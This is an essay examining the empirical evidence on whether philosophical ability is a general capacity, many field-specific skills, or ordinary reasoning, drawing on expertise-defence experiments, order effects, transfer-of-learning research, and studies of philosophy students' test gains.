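Reflection tests are part of a wider debate about whether rationality differs from intelligence. The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak have long argued that it does. They say that intelligence tests leave out much of good thinking, such as weighing evidence against one's own opinion, and they have built a separate test to measure it. Their critics reply that scores on the two kinds of test are so closely correlated that there may be little left for a separate factor to explain.

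The dispute over whether rationality is separate from intelligence has the same form as the one about philosophy and ordinary reasoning, and can go wrong in the same ways. If rationality correlates strongly with intelligence, a noisy intelligence test can make the two look separate. The content of the tests also matters. Byrd cites several findings that the original reflection test gives results very similar to those of a general mathematics test, so he used fewer numerical questions.

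His own results give the separatists some indirect support. Besides reflection, he measured logical skill with seven syllogisms, numeracy with four questions about chance, and open-mindedness with a questionnaire on whether people should revise their beliefs. When he analyzed all four together, they predicted different opinions. Open-mindedness predicted opinions on five of the eight questions, including God and the trolley problem. Logical skill predicted three, including politics and personal identity, and numeracy predicted almost nothing. If all four measured one ability equally well, they should have predicted much the same opinions. But open-mindedness was self-reported, and people who think of themselves as open-minded may share a culture as well as a way of thinking.

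The most important possibility for philosophy is that what looks like a special talent is one of these dispositions. A person who habitually looks for reasons against her own view would do better in every field than an equally intelligent person who did not, so she would have a general advantage that intelligence tests don't measure. The habit would help her just as much on a jury, so whether to call it a philosophical capacity or a good habit of ordinary reasoning is largely a matter of words.

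### Wisdom from one situation to the next

All of these studies treat a person's score as a fairly fixed trait. The psychologist Igor Grossmann and his colleagues have questioned this for wise reasoning, which for them includes recognising the limits of one's knowledge and considering other people's points of view. They found that how wisely a person reasons varies from one problem to another, and that this variation is large compared with the differences between people. For example, people tend to reason more wisely about a friend's problems than about their own.

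At first sight this favours separate skills, but a person can vary a great deal from one occasion to the next and still have a stable average. Suppose that lasting differences between people account for only a third of the variation in scores on single occasions. Two such scores from the same group of people will correlate at just 0.33. If a researcher averages ten occasions for each person and compares the result with the average of ten more, the correlation rises to

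(10 × 0.33) / (1 + 9 × 0.33) ≈ 0.83.

A philosopher's ability may therefore be hard to judge from one essay on one problem, but much easier to judge from twenty essays. Many apparent differences between fields could have the same cause. If somebody handles Newcomb's problem well one day and Thomson's loop case badly the next, she may be better at decision theory than at ethics, or she may have had a bad day. A researcher can find out only by giving her several problems in each field and checking whether the difference lasts.

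Grossmann's findings also suggest that people may reason worse about questions that concern their own lives, a difference that doesn't follow the divisions of philosophy. For example, a philosopher who eats meat may have more trouble with the moral status of pigs than with the trolley problem, although both belong to ethics.

### Opinions and ability

The earlier figures on how philosophers divide over Newcomb's problem come from the 2020 PhilPapers survey. Respondents to the PhilPapers surveys answer questions on nearly every field, but their answers don't supply the missing evidence. The surveys record only which view a philosopher accepts or leans towards, not their reasons, so they have the same weakness as any test that marks people on their conclusions.

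Researchers can still use such answers to learn which views philosophers tend to hold together. Byrd notes that, in Bourget and Chalmers's earlier data, belief in God correlated with other views that reject a purely natural world, and doubts about whether science describes reality correlated with certain views about names. A factor analyst could extract a common factor from these answers, and it might well be strong. But it would summarise a general outlook, so a high score wouldn't indicate philosophical ability.

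Counting how often a person's survey answers match the majority view of specialists would measure ability only in a field where the specialists were nearly always right. Checking whether the person's answers contradict each other is more promising, but people rarely contradict themselves outright in a survey. A consequentialist who refuses to turn the trolley looks inconsistent, but may have a good explanation that the survey has no space for, such as a belief that drivers who make exceptions to safety rules do more harm in the long run.

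Testing the three views would require scoring the quality of the same people's reasoning in several fields of philosophy. No well-known study appears to have done this. Byrd's surveys cover several fields but don't measure how well people reason, and the reflection tests and most of the test scores cited in favor of philosophy students measure reasoning outside philosophy. Psychologists are confident that mental abilities in general correlate, so philosophical ones likely do too. Nobody knows how strongly, or whether any correlation would remain after accounting for ordinary reasoning ability.

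The study could use ordinary methods. A few hundred people, not all of them philosophers, could each write short answers to several unfamiliar problems in ethics, decision theory and epistemology. Different graders would mark each field without knowing who wrote the answers, and the participants would also take a long, reliable reasoning test. The marking would be tedious and expensive, which may be the main reason no one has done the study. The results would show whether scores in the three fields correlate and how much of the correlation ordinary reasoning explains, but either Spearman's single general factor or Thomson's many overlapping bonds could still account for the correlation.

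## Whether trained philosophers judge better

Since about 2010, researchers have compared trained philosophers' judgments about imaginary cases with other people's. They wanted to know whether philosophers are justified in relying on such judgments. A few of their experiments also bear on whether philosophical competence is one ability or many, because they compare specialists with philosophers from other fields, and the three views predict different results for that comparison.

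### The expertise defence

In the early 2000s, experimental philosophers began using questionnaires to put well-known thought experiments to ordinary people. They found that people's verdicts changed with things that should make no difference. In one case, Mr Truetemp correctly believes that his room is at 71 degrees because something in his brain, unknown to him, makes his temperature estimates perfectly accurate. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg reported in 2008 that people were less likely to say he knows the temperature just after reading about a clear case of knowledge than just after reading about a clear case of ignorance. Other researchers found that order also affected verdicts on trolley cases. Some critics concluded that philosophers should restrict their use of imaginary cases or even give them up.

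Some of the early findings have not held up. In 2001, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich reported that verdicts on a Gettier case varied with people's cultural background, but later research found that a clear majority of lay people across cultures and languages agree with philosophers about such cases. But according to Horvath's *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy* (2022), most experiments in the field replicate fairly well, so philosophers can't dismiss the challenge as bad science.

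Nearly all participants in the early studies were lay people, mostly American undergraduates. Williamson and others therefore replied that trained philosophers' judgments resist these biases, an argument known as the expertise defence. *The Expertise Defense and Experimental Philosophy of Free Will* quotes two of Williamson's comparisons. The first is that philosophy students learn to apply general concepts to particular examples much as law students learn to analyse hypothetical cases. The second is that nobody expects physicists to stop work and investigate their own competence because untrained undergraduates are bad at laboratory experiments. On this view, critics who think philosophers are unreliable should test philosophers.

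Jesper Ryberg objected that philosophy differs from the subjects in these comparisons. People who have never heard of the trolley problem can reach a clear verdict on it within a minute, while someone who has hardly played chess has at most a vague feeling about a position. If people have these verdicts before any training, it is not obvious what training adds.

Horvath distinguishes two claims that defenders could be making. The first, mastery, is that philosophers' verdicts are far better than other people's, as chess masters' judgments about chess are better than amateurs'. (By the usual rating formula, an average club player beats an average international master in about 0.6% of games.) The second, immunity, is that philosophers start from the same everyday concepts as everyone else but are less easily swayed by order, wording and similar factors. Philosophers could have mastery without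 complete immunity. Chess masters are susceptible to some order effects, but an amateur would still do well to take their advice.

### Philosophers' verdicts

Nobody has an answer key for philosophical cases, so Horvath proposes that mastery should, at a minimum, make philosophers' verdicts differ greatly from lay people's. They generally don't. In 2012 Edouard Machery tested a story by Saul Kripke in which a man called Schmidt proved the theorem that made Kurt Gödel famous, and Gödel stole it. Kripke held that the name "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel, even though what most people believe about him would be true of Schmidt. In Machery's test, 83.9% of philosophers of language and 76.9% of lay people agreed with Kripke, a difference that was not statistically significant.

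In 2016 Horvath and Alex Wiegmann compared epistemologists, who specialise in the theory of knowledge, with lay people. The two groups differed significantly on some cases, but their average ratings always fell on the same side of the scale. The epistemologists had a clear advantage in one story, about a little girl and the outcome of a coin flip. Only 3.8% of them agreed that she knew the outcome, compared with 33.8% of lay people. When the researchers gave six versions of the story to 178 more lay people, 36% still agreed.

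The epistemologists also disagreed with the textbooks about a well-known kind of case, in which someone looks at a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes. The textbook answer is that he does not know it is a barn, because he could so easily have been looking at a fake. The epistemologists' ratings were divided, but on average they thought that people in such cases do know. If specialists can disagree with the textbook consensus, researchers should be careful about using it to mark other people's answers.

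*Philosophical Expertise Put to the Test* (Schindler and Saint-Germier, 2022) tested 484 philosophers and non-philosophers. The groups' verdicts differed significantly on only three of six cases, all from outside ethics. Philosophers' verdicts were closer to the textbook consensus on half the cases, but they may have remembered the textbook answers.

These results count against mastery, but Horvath's comparison with chess makes them look worse than they are. A grandmaster and a beginner will agree about a position in which White can checkmate in one move. Philosophers usually design their cases to be similarly easy to judge, because a counterexample works best if nearly every reader gives the same verdict. Since most lay people agree with Gettier about Smith, an expert has little room to do better. Gettier's achievement was to think of the case. An experiment that only asks for verdicts on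 finished cases leaves out the work that probably separates good philosophers from mediocre ones.

### Order, wording and personality

It is easier to test whether philosophers resist irrelevant influences than whether they judge correctly, because an experimenter can measure how far a verdict moves without knowing which verdict is correct. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether the order of moral cases affected the verdicts of people outside universities, academics in other subjects, philosophers, and ethicists. They used pairs of related cases, such as turning a trolley and pushing a man into its path, killing and letting die, or a driver who passes out and hits a tree and one who passes out and kills someone. Order affected verdicts by roughly the same amount in every group. In a second study, published in 2015, they again found the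 effect in philosophers. It was no smaller when participants were made to stop and reflect, or among those who said they knew the cases well, had a settled opinion about them, or were experts on them.

One criticism of the 2012 experiment is that people judged each case before reading the next, so they may have learned something from the first case, which would not be a mistake. This criticism has less force against another of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's findings, that order also affected which general moral principles people endorsed. Everyone had read the same cases by then, so what they had learned should not have depended on the order.

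In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini objects that the cases were familiar to philosophers but not to lay people, so the two groups were not doing the same task. A lay person forms a new opinion about the trolley problem, while a philosopher may be recalling an old one or deliberately holding back. This is a fair criticism of the comparison between groups. But people with settled opinions would presumably repeat them whatever the order of the cases, and in the 2015 study the order affected even people who said their opinions were settled.

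Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020) found that ethicists' verdicts on pushing a man in front of a train depended on whether they first saw the case with two options, pushing him or doing nothing, or with those two and four more in between. Guido Löhr (2019) gave philosophers and lay people different versions of Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that would give a person a lifetime of pleasant illusions. The philosophers were somewhat more consistent across versions, but 29% of them still gave inconsistent answers.

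Horvath and Wiegmann ran a broader test in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, adapting five known effects of wording and context to moral cases. In one case, a man on a pier can divert a shark from five swimmers by making a noise, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. They asked whether he should make the noise, describing the result either as five people saved or as one person killed. Another case was based on a famous experiment about a disease, in which people respond differently to the same prospect when it is described as deaths rather than lives saved.

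Across all five cases, the manipulation affected both groups. The effect was somewhat larger in lay people, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Philosophers were clearly affected in the disease case. In the shark case, the effect was significant only in lay people. Horvath and Wiegmann regard this as a genuine advantage for the philosophers. It may be one, but a significant effect in only one group does not show that the groups differ. One of the authors also acknowledged, in the discussion beneath their post, that the shark result would not survive a correction for testing several cases. Similarly, the 2020 experiment does not show that ethicists are worse than lay people, even though the effect of the extra options was significant only in ethicists.

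Later research has undermined some of the evidence against philosophers. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich reported in 2013 that philosophers' moral verdicts depended on whether a story was about "you" or someone else, to the same extent as lay people's. Horvath and Wiegmann tested this effect as one of their five and found it in neither group. Tobia, Chapman and Stich reported that the smell of a disinfectant influenced philosophers' moral judgments, but such results are now in serious doubt.

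Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) tested whether a lasting trait, extraversion, is related to opinions about free will. They asked German participants whether people in a deterministic universe, where earlier conditions cause every action, could still act freely and be responsible. Participants also took a ten-question test of knowledge about the free-will debate. Those who knew more were less inclined to think that free will is compatible with determinism, and test scores explained 9% of the variation in opinions. Warmth, a part of extraversion, explained about another 5%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2. This link was about as strong in earlier studies of lay people, and it did not weaken noticeably as knowledge increased.

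This experiment is weaker evidence about competence than the others. One question on the knowledge test, for example, is whether the trolley problem is about two trains on a collision course. The test measures what people have read, and someone can know all of it and still reason badly about free will. In a validation sample of 44 philosophy graduate students, the average score was only 2.9. A link with personality partly explains who takes which side in a debate where philosophers were already known to disagree, but it doesn't show that anyone's opinion is unstable.

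### Specialists and philosophers from other fields

If philosophers judge better than undergraduates, the reason could be a general ability, practice on particular cases, or many more years of reading. Comparing specialists with other philosophers is more informative because both groups have philosophical training, but only the specialists have spent years on the problems in the test.

In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 experiment, ethicists, other philosophers and academics in other subjects were equally susceptible to order effects. So neither general training in philosophy nor specialising in ethics seems to have made their verdicts more stable. In Machery's experiment on language, different groups of experts from philosophy and linguistics disagreed significantly about cases like Gödel's. This shows that people's specialisms can be related to their verdicts, but not that specialising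 improves those verdicts.

Fischer, Engelhardt and Herbelot (2022), in *Philosophers' linguistic expertise*, studied a more basic step in judging a case, which is understanding the sentences that describe it. They recruited 92 psychology undergraduates, 22 philosophers who specialised in perception, and 72 philosophers who did no research or teaching on it. Participants rated the plausibility of short sentences from 1 to 5. Some sentences described a person who "sees" problems that lie behind him, and others a person who is "aware of" such problems. Both can mean that he knows what problems he had in the past. But "see" usually suggests that something is in front of the person, and readers have trouble dropping that suggestion even when it makes no sense. If they rate the "see" sentences lower than the "aware" sentences, the gap measures this bias.

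All three groups showed the bias. The standardised gap was 0.40 for the undergraduates, 0.69 for the other philosophers and 0.78 for the philosophers of perception. Fischer and colleagues explain that the gap was larger for philosophers because they rated the "aware" sentences higher, not because they rated the "see" sentences lower, so it is not evidence of a stronger bias. They conclude that philosophers are probably better in general at setting aside an unwanted suggestion, but no better when it is hardest to set aside. The evidence for the general advantage is mixed, because the advantage was clear for sentences about visible objects but not for sentences about abstract things such as problems. The comparison group consisted of psychology students, so people trained in other fields, such as historians, might have the same advantage.

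The specialists had a particular reason to respond differently. In their own literature "aware" usually refers to perceiving, so the researchers predicted that years of reading it would make them worse at interpreting the abstract "aware" sentences. They found no significant difference between the two groups of philosophers on these sentences or on the "see" sentences. However, with groups of 22 and 72, the standard error of the difference is about

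√(1/22 + 1/72) ≈ 0.24

standard deviations. A true difference would have to be nearly 0.7 standard deviations for the experiment to detect it four times out of five. The result makes a very large effect of specialisation unlikely, but a modest one could easily have gone unnoticed.

A better experiment would test ethicists and epistemologists on cases from both fields. Suppose the order in which cases are presented shifts lay people's verdicts by 20 percentage points in each field. The table gives invented figures for how far the philosophers' verdicts might shift if each view were right, assuming training protects against order effects in the way that view allows.

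| | Ethicists, ethics cases | Ethicists, knowledge cases | Epistemologists, ethics cases | Epistemologists, knowledge cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general capacity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Many separate skills | 5 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Ordinary reasoning only | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's findings resemble the bottom row for the ethics cases. No well-known experiment covers the other half of the design. Even results that matched the whole bottom row would not show whether philosophical competence is one ability or many, because either a general capacity or several specific skills could improve philosophers' work without making their verdicts more stable.

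### Understanding the case

Some defenders of philosophers' expertise accept that philosophers are no more immune to bias than lay people. Schindler and Saint-Germier argue that philosophers' verdicts could still be better because philosophers are better informed about what matters in a case. They tested this by asking people to judge, for example, whether a case was possible and which of its features were relevant. Philosophers and lay people differed significantly in these skills, although their overall response patterns were fairly similar.

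*The Expertise Defense and Experimental Philosophy of Free Will* makes a similar argument about the free will debate. In an experiment by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues, a supercomputer deduces from the laws of nature, twenty years before Jeremy is born, that he will rob a bank. He does, and 83% of participants said he was to blame. Philosophers had taken such answers as evidence that ordinary people think responsibility is compatible with determinism. But later research suggests that most people without training misunderstand what determinism is. If so, participants may have been judging a different case sensibly, and philosophers would have the advantage of understanding the case they were asked about.

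Philosophers can understand a question better than lay people and still be equally biased by the order in which cases are presented. Suppose we knew the right answers, and lay people gave them 50% of the time in one order and 70% in the other, while philosophers gave them 75% and 95% of the time. The order would shift both groups by 20 points, but philosophers would still do better in their worse order than lay people in their better one. The same point appears in the defence of philosophers' judgments about free will, which uses the example of parole judges. In one much-disputed study, judges were less likely to grant parole the longer it had been since they had eaten, but most people would still trust a judge over a novice.

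The example shows that equal bias does not imply equal accuracy, but it does not show that philosophers are more accurate. Nobody can measure that without knowing the correct answers. Understanding the question seems to be necessary for a good verdict but far from enough to reach the right one. Specialists on free will understand determinism very well but still disagree about whether it rules out responsibility.

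It is also unclear what kind of ability this is. It could be knowledge that helps with one group of problems, such as knowing what determinism means. It could also be a more general skill, such as noticing exactly what a story stipulates, though lawyers and careful readers have that skill too.

### Expertise in argument

Peter Singer wrote in 1972 that it would be surprising if moral philosophers were not generally better placed than other people to reach sound moral conclusions. He cited their skill in logical reasoning, understanding of ethical theory, knowledge of the relevant facts and time to think. None of these is a talent for first reactions, and Nado likewise thinks that philosophers probably have expertise, but not in having intuitions. She does not offer this expertise as an answer to the experiments. A philosopher's immediate response to Thomson's looped-track case might be no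 better than anyone else's, and her training might matter only when she has to explain or abandon that response.

Horvath agrees, and calls philosophers' expertise in judging cases "largely a myth". He thinks analysing arguments is one of the most plausible kinds of expertise for philosophers to claim. He builds on work by Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen, who found that the inventors of well-known thought experiments usually argue for their verdicts. In Gettier's second example, Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own one, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Gettier gives a reason for denying that Smith knows this, namely that his belief is true "by the sheerest coincidence", rather than just asking readers for their reaction.

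If philosophers typically work this way, most of the experiments tested something they do not usually rely on. Some philosophers, such as Frances Kamm in ethics, do openly rely on intuitions about cases, and Horvath says nobody knows how common each practice is.

The difficulty is that arguments need premises, which may themselves be intuitions. A reader who accepts Gettier's reason, for example, must already think that a belief true by coincidence is not knowledge. Horvath replies that such premises are often general principles, and that experimenters have hardly tested people's reactions to those. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman did test some moral principles, and found that the order in which philosophers read the cases affected which principles they accepted. If a philosopher accepts a principle because of that order, her conclusion depends on the order too, even if her argument is flawless.

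Another worry is that people reach a verdict first and invent the argument afterwards. Tomasz Wysocki asked people whether someone who reads the time from a stopped clock knows the time. He reported in 2017 that giving them an argument for or against made no significant difference to their verdicts. But his argument in favour was poor, since it relied only on the belief being useful. Horvath and Wiegmann repeated the experiment with a better argument, and verdicts changed. They changed again in a larger experiment in which friends discussed three Gettier cases. So arguments can influence verdicts, though weak ones may have little effect. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks philosophy can make progress by argument, but it doesn't show that philosophers argue better than other people.

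There is very little direct evidence on whether trained philosophers judge better. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn reported in 1991 that graduate students in philosophy were generally better at evaluating arguments and evidence than people with expertise in other areas, such as teachers and parole officers. But she studied only five philosophy students, and they may have been good at this before they began their training. Schindler and Saint-Germier's experiment is closer to the work philosophers do than simply asking people for a verdict, but it measures how people interpret cases, not how well they construct or criticise arguments.

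A proper test would ask ethicists, epistemologists and academics in other subjects to find the best objection to each of several arguments from ethics and epistemology. Cooper and colleagues' raters largely agreed about how strong critiques were, so other philosophers could probably mark the answers fairly. The test should also include non-philosophical arguments, such as ones about a medical trial or a contract, to separate philosophical ability from ordinary reasoning.

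### What equal bias shows about each view

The ordinary-reasoning view fits these experiments best, since it predicts that philosophers will share most of other people's biases. But the support is weak, because someone who holds either of the other views could expect the same result. For example, philosophers might have many specific skills but, for lack of feedback, no skill at giving stable verdicts.

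The results count more strongly against the claim that each field trains its members to judge its own cases well. Ethicists have had more practice with trolley problems than almost anyone, and there is no sign that this makes their verdicts steadier. Someone who believes in separate skills can still point to the cases of the little girl and the coin flip, where epistemologists did much better than lay people. But no philosophers from other fields were tested for comparison, so we can't tell whether studying knowledge made the difference or whether any philosopher would have done as well.

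The experiments are evidence against a general capacity that includes a general resistance to bias, at least if philosophical training strengthens that capacity or departments select for it. They provide much less evidence about a capacity for finding new distinctions and objections, because a ten-minute questionnaire tests some of the evaluating in Dai's model of philosophical reasoning but gives people almost no chance to propose their own arguments.

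Even if trained philosophers clearly judged better, that would not show that studying philosophy was the cause, and the same is true of their higher scores on reflection tests. To find out what training does, researchers have to measure the same people before and after it, or randomly assign some people to receive it.

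## Whether learning carries over from one kind of problem to another

Psychologists have studied the transfer of learning for more than a century, mostly in subjects other than philosophy, and have usually found less of it than teachers hoped for. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth challenged the belief that hard school subjects such as Latin strengthen the mind in general. They had people practise small tasks, such as estimating the areas of rectangles, and then tested them on similar ones, such as estimating the areas of other shapes. The practice helped less with the new tasks than with the old ones, and its effects were uneven. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements.

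On this theory, learning should carry over from Newcomb's boxes to the psychological twins, but hardly at all to Smith's coins. Some elements, however, occur in nearly every philosophical problem, such as spotting a premise that the author left unstated. The theory allows learning to carry over widely within philosophy if these shared elements account for much of the difficulty, but not if they are the easy part, as a believer in separate skills suspects.

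### What counts as far

In 2002 the psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued that researchers disagreed about far transfer partly because they meant different things by "far". They proposed describing any case of transfer by its content and its context. Content covers what people learned (a fixed procedure or a general principle, for example), how the researcher measures improvement, and whether people have to notice for themselves that the lesson applies. Willingham's students, who understood a principle but missed the occasions for using it, would fail when they had to notice this for themselves.

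Context has six dimensions: the field of knowledge, the physical setting, the time since learning, the purpose of the task, whether people work alone or together, and the form of the task, such as writing or speech. Suppose a student takes a course on the theory of knowledge and sits an ethics exam in the same room a week later. The transfer would be far in subject but near in almost everything else. If she used the same lesson five years later while arguing with her brother about their father's care, the transfer would be far on nearly every dimension. A university could therefore learn something about its courses from a good exam result, but rather little about whether graduates use what they learned in their lives.

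### Chess, music and memory

Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined the results of many studies on whether learning chess or music, or practising memory tasks, improves school marks or general intelligence. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), they reported that the average benefits were small, and smallest in the best-designed studies. When researchers compared the trained group with people who had done some other new activity, the benefits outside the trained skill were close to zero. Memory training did help with similar memory tasks.

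An active control group does a different engaging activity from the one being tested. Without such a group, researchers can easily mistake the effects of novelty and attention for transfer. For example, a school might give one class chess lessons for a term and leave another class on its normal timetable. The chess players improve by six points on a maths test and the others by two, so chess appears to have added four points. But the chess players also had an enthusiastic visitor every week and knew that people expected them to improve. If a third class spent the term learning photography from an equally enthusiastic visitor and improved by five points, only one point of the chess players' improvement would be due to chess itself.

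This record is a reason to expect little transfer from philosophy too. The comparison is imperfect, because chess positions never occur in a maths test, whereas the arguments that philosophy students practise on occur in every subject. McPeck would reply that arguments about different subjects have too little in common for skill with one kind to carry over to another.

### Philosophy majors in the United States

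American philosophy majors do very well on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) and the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Philosophy departments often advertise these scores, but they may show only that able students choose philosophy. In *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2024) reviewed the research and added some findings of their own. Students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course already scored far above the general population on a reflection test like the one with the bat and ball. Prinzing and Vazquez concluded that there was no strong evidence either way about the effects of studying philosophy.

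In *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2025) used surveys of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges and universities, including 4,843 philosophy majors. The students answered questions at the start of their first year and the end of their last. They reported their SAT scores from before college, and the earlier cohorts also reported any GRE and LSAT scores. Later cohorts rated themselves on two scales: Habits of Mind, which covers behaviour such as curiosity and intellectual rigour, and Pluralistic Orientation, which in effect measures open-mindedness.

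Students who already scored higher on some measures were more likely to major in philosophy. A student whose SAT verbal score was one standard deviation higher had 57% greater odds of choosing the major, compared with 34% for Habits of Mind and 13% for Pluralistic Orientation. SAT maths scores made no significant difference.

To separate learning from selection, Prinzing and Vazquez compared students' final scores after adjusting for where they had started. Family income, good schools and the like will mostly have had their effect by the time a student reaches college, so the starting score should reflect them even if nobody has measured them. If philosophy majors did well only because of who they were on arrival, the adjustment should make them look ordinary. It did so on only one of the five measures:

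| Measure | Adjusted lead of philosophy majors, in standard deviations | Rank among majors |
|---|---|---|
| GRE verbal | 0.48 | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE quantitative | No significant difference | 30th of 57 |
| Habits of Mind | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Pluralistic Orientation | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

The lead was 33 points on the verbal test, which was marked out of 800, and about 2 points on the LSAT, which has a top score of 180. Prinzing and Vazquez got much the same results with a second method, which weighted students based on how likely someone with their scores, politics, religion and family background was to choose philosophy.

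Many studies of chess cannot separate the effect of chess from the effects of novelty and attention from teachers. The comparison with other majors helps with this problem because history and physics majors also spent four years on demanding work with attentive teachers. The novelty of college therefore cannot explain why philosophy majors ended up ahead of them. However, students chose their own majors, and adjusting for starting scores accounts for earlier differences only to the extent that those scores measure the right ability.

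This matters most for the LSAT, which is mainly a test of logic, because the SAT has no section devoted to logical reasoning. Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge the difficulty. To see how large it could be, suppose that future philosophers arrive 0.6 standard deviations ahead of other students in both SAT scores and logical reasoning, that the two correlate at 0.7 within each group, and that studying philosophy does nothing for anybody's logic. The adjustment then removes 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of their lead in logic and leaves

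0.6 − 0.42 = 0.18

standard deviations, about half the lead they actually had on the LSAT. The verbal result is safer, because the verbal sections of the SAT and GRE are similar tests, and it is also larger.

It is also possible that only the best philosophy students take the GRE or LSAT, while average students in other subjects take them. Prinzing and Vazquez checked whether high SAT scores predicted taking these tests more strongly among philosophers than among others, and found no sign that they did. This makes selection by ability, as measured by the SAT, less likely, but philosophers who take the LSAT could still be unusual in other ways, such as how hard they prepare. The two rating scales have a different weakness, because students who spend four years hearing that philosophers question their assumptions may become more inclined to say that they do so themselves.

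Vazquez and Prinzing (2025) disclose in *Studying philosophy does make people better thinkers*, their summary for general readers, that the American Philosophical Association paid for the research. The association has advertised philosophy students' test scores, so it has an interest in the result, although the researchers have published their code. Vazquez and Prinzing also note that their measures do not show whether graduates use their abilities to seek the truth or to benefit themselves.

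If the effect is real, learning transferred out of philosophy, since students who practised on arguments about knowledge and duty got better at reading and reasoning about other things. The transfer was fairly near, because they improved at tasks much like those they had practised and not at mathematics. The general-capacity and ordinary-reasoning views both predict something like this. Someone who believes that skills are very narrow would not have expected it, but someone who counts careful reading as one skill could easily accept it.

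Prinzing and Vazquez's study does not show that skill transfers between fields of philosophy. They suggest that future researchers compare students who concentrate on ethics with those who concentrate on metaphysics. If both groups took only the LSAT, the comparison would show which field is better training for the LSAT, but not whether the ethics students had become better at metaphysics.

### Diagrams of arguments

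A philosophy major involves many activities, and the survey cannot show which of them help. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, tested one of them, drawing diagrams of arguments, in a 12-week seminar they taught to first-year students at Princeton University. Students put each claim in its own box and joined it to the claim it supported with a green bracket marked "because", or to the claim it opposed with a red one marked "however". If the author had left out a premise the argument needed, students added it in a box with a dashed border.

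Gettier concludes that Smith does not know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. The claim that Smith's belief is true by luck supports this conclusion only together with the claim that nobody knows something they have got right by luck, so the two belong under one green bracket. Students often put such claims under separate brackets, as if each were a reason on its own. They also mistook one premise for a reason to believe another, and left out important assumptions.

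The students practised for about ten hours a week, mostly on real philosophical texts, including work by Thomson on abortion, Foot on killing and letting die, and David Lewis on free will. The instructors rarely explained the readings. Instead, they wrote detailed comments on every diagram, and they did not tell students their marks during the term.

Between 2013 and 2017, 105 students took the seminar. The researchers also recruited 56 other first-year students, focusing on those who had wanted to take it but could not get a place. Both groups answered LSAT logical reasoning questions at the start and end of a term, taking two versions of the test in random order. The questions were very different from the seminar's exercises.

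Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end than at the start, and the others only 0.48 more. Cullen and colleagues report the difference as 0.71 standard deviations. Part of it probably comes from the starting scores. The seminar students began 1.5 questions behind, and on average each extra question right on the first test went with 0.4 fewer gained by the second. That accounts for about 0.6 of the difference between the groups:

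(2.6 − 0.48) − 0.4 × 1.5 ≈ 1.5 questions.

The researchers' own adjusted figure is also 1.5.

Boggess and Bendit-Shtull, in *Analysis of Argument Visualization Study*, reanalysed the data using several methods to make the groups more comparable, and got estimates of between 1.38 and 1.66 questions. They also found that an unmeasured factor could explain the result if it made some students at least 1.6 times as likely as similar students to take the seminar and also affected how much they improved. They think this is conceivable. Students who felt weak at logic, for example, might have been keener to enrol and have had more to gain.

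The other students took normal Princeton courses but had no comparable weekly sessions, so they were not an active control group. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the gain might come from ten hours a week of close attention to arguments, with or without diagrams. They also describe earlier research in which students took both the LSAT questions and a well-known critical-thinking test, and the gains were three times smaller on the LSAT questions. Apparently, people can make a course look much better at teaching thinking by choosing a favorable test.

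Like the survey of majors, this study suggests that what students learn in philosophy carries over to other subjects, in this case from journal articles about abortion to short passages on unrelated topics. Both tasks require working out which claims support which others, and this is a large common element in Thorndike and Woodworth's sense. Every field of philosophy requires it too, so it would be surprising if the seminar had improved students' LSAT answers without also helping them follow arguments about knowledge.

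The researchers did test philosophical work, but only on material the seminar covered. For one unit in one term, the 15 seminar students and the students in a large introductory lecture course read the same texts and wrote essays on the same topics. A grader marked the 15 seminar essays and a random sample of 44 from the lecture course without knowing who had written them. The seminar essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on average, and 81% of them scored above the average lecture-course essay. The grader scored structure, accuracy and understanding separately, but the three scores agreed so closely that they may reflect a single overall impression.

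Of all the measures used in these studies, these essays come closest to testing philosophical competence directly. They show that practice in analysing arguments can improve philosophy essays, at least on topics the class has read about. With a small change, the seminar could also have tested transfer between fields. Half the students could have diagrammed only texts about killing and the other half only texts about free will, and then everyone could have written about both.

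### Philosophy in English primary schools

Some of the strongest experimental designs come from research on much younger students. In Philosophy for Children, which Matthew Lipman developed in New Jersey in the 1970s, a class sits in a circle and discusses a question the pupils have chosen. The teacher begins with a story or film about a topic such as truth, fairness or bullying, and presses the pupils to give reasons, find counterexamples and change their minds in response to good arguments.

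Early studies were encouraging. Gorard, Siddiqui and See's *Philosophy for Children* (2015) cites a review that found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations on various outcomes. But many of the studies were small, and some used a reasoning test that Lipman's institute had commissioned to measure what its lessons taught. In Lipman's first study, he taught the 20 pupils himself. One early English study compared 15 pupils doing philosophy with 17 getting extra English lessons, and the philosophy group made larger gains in reading. But with 32 pupils from one school, a few unusual children could have produced the difference.

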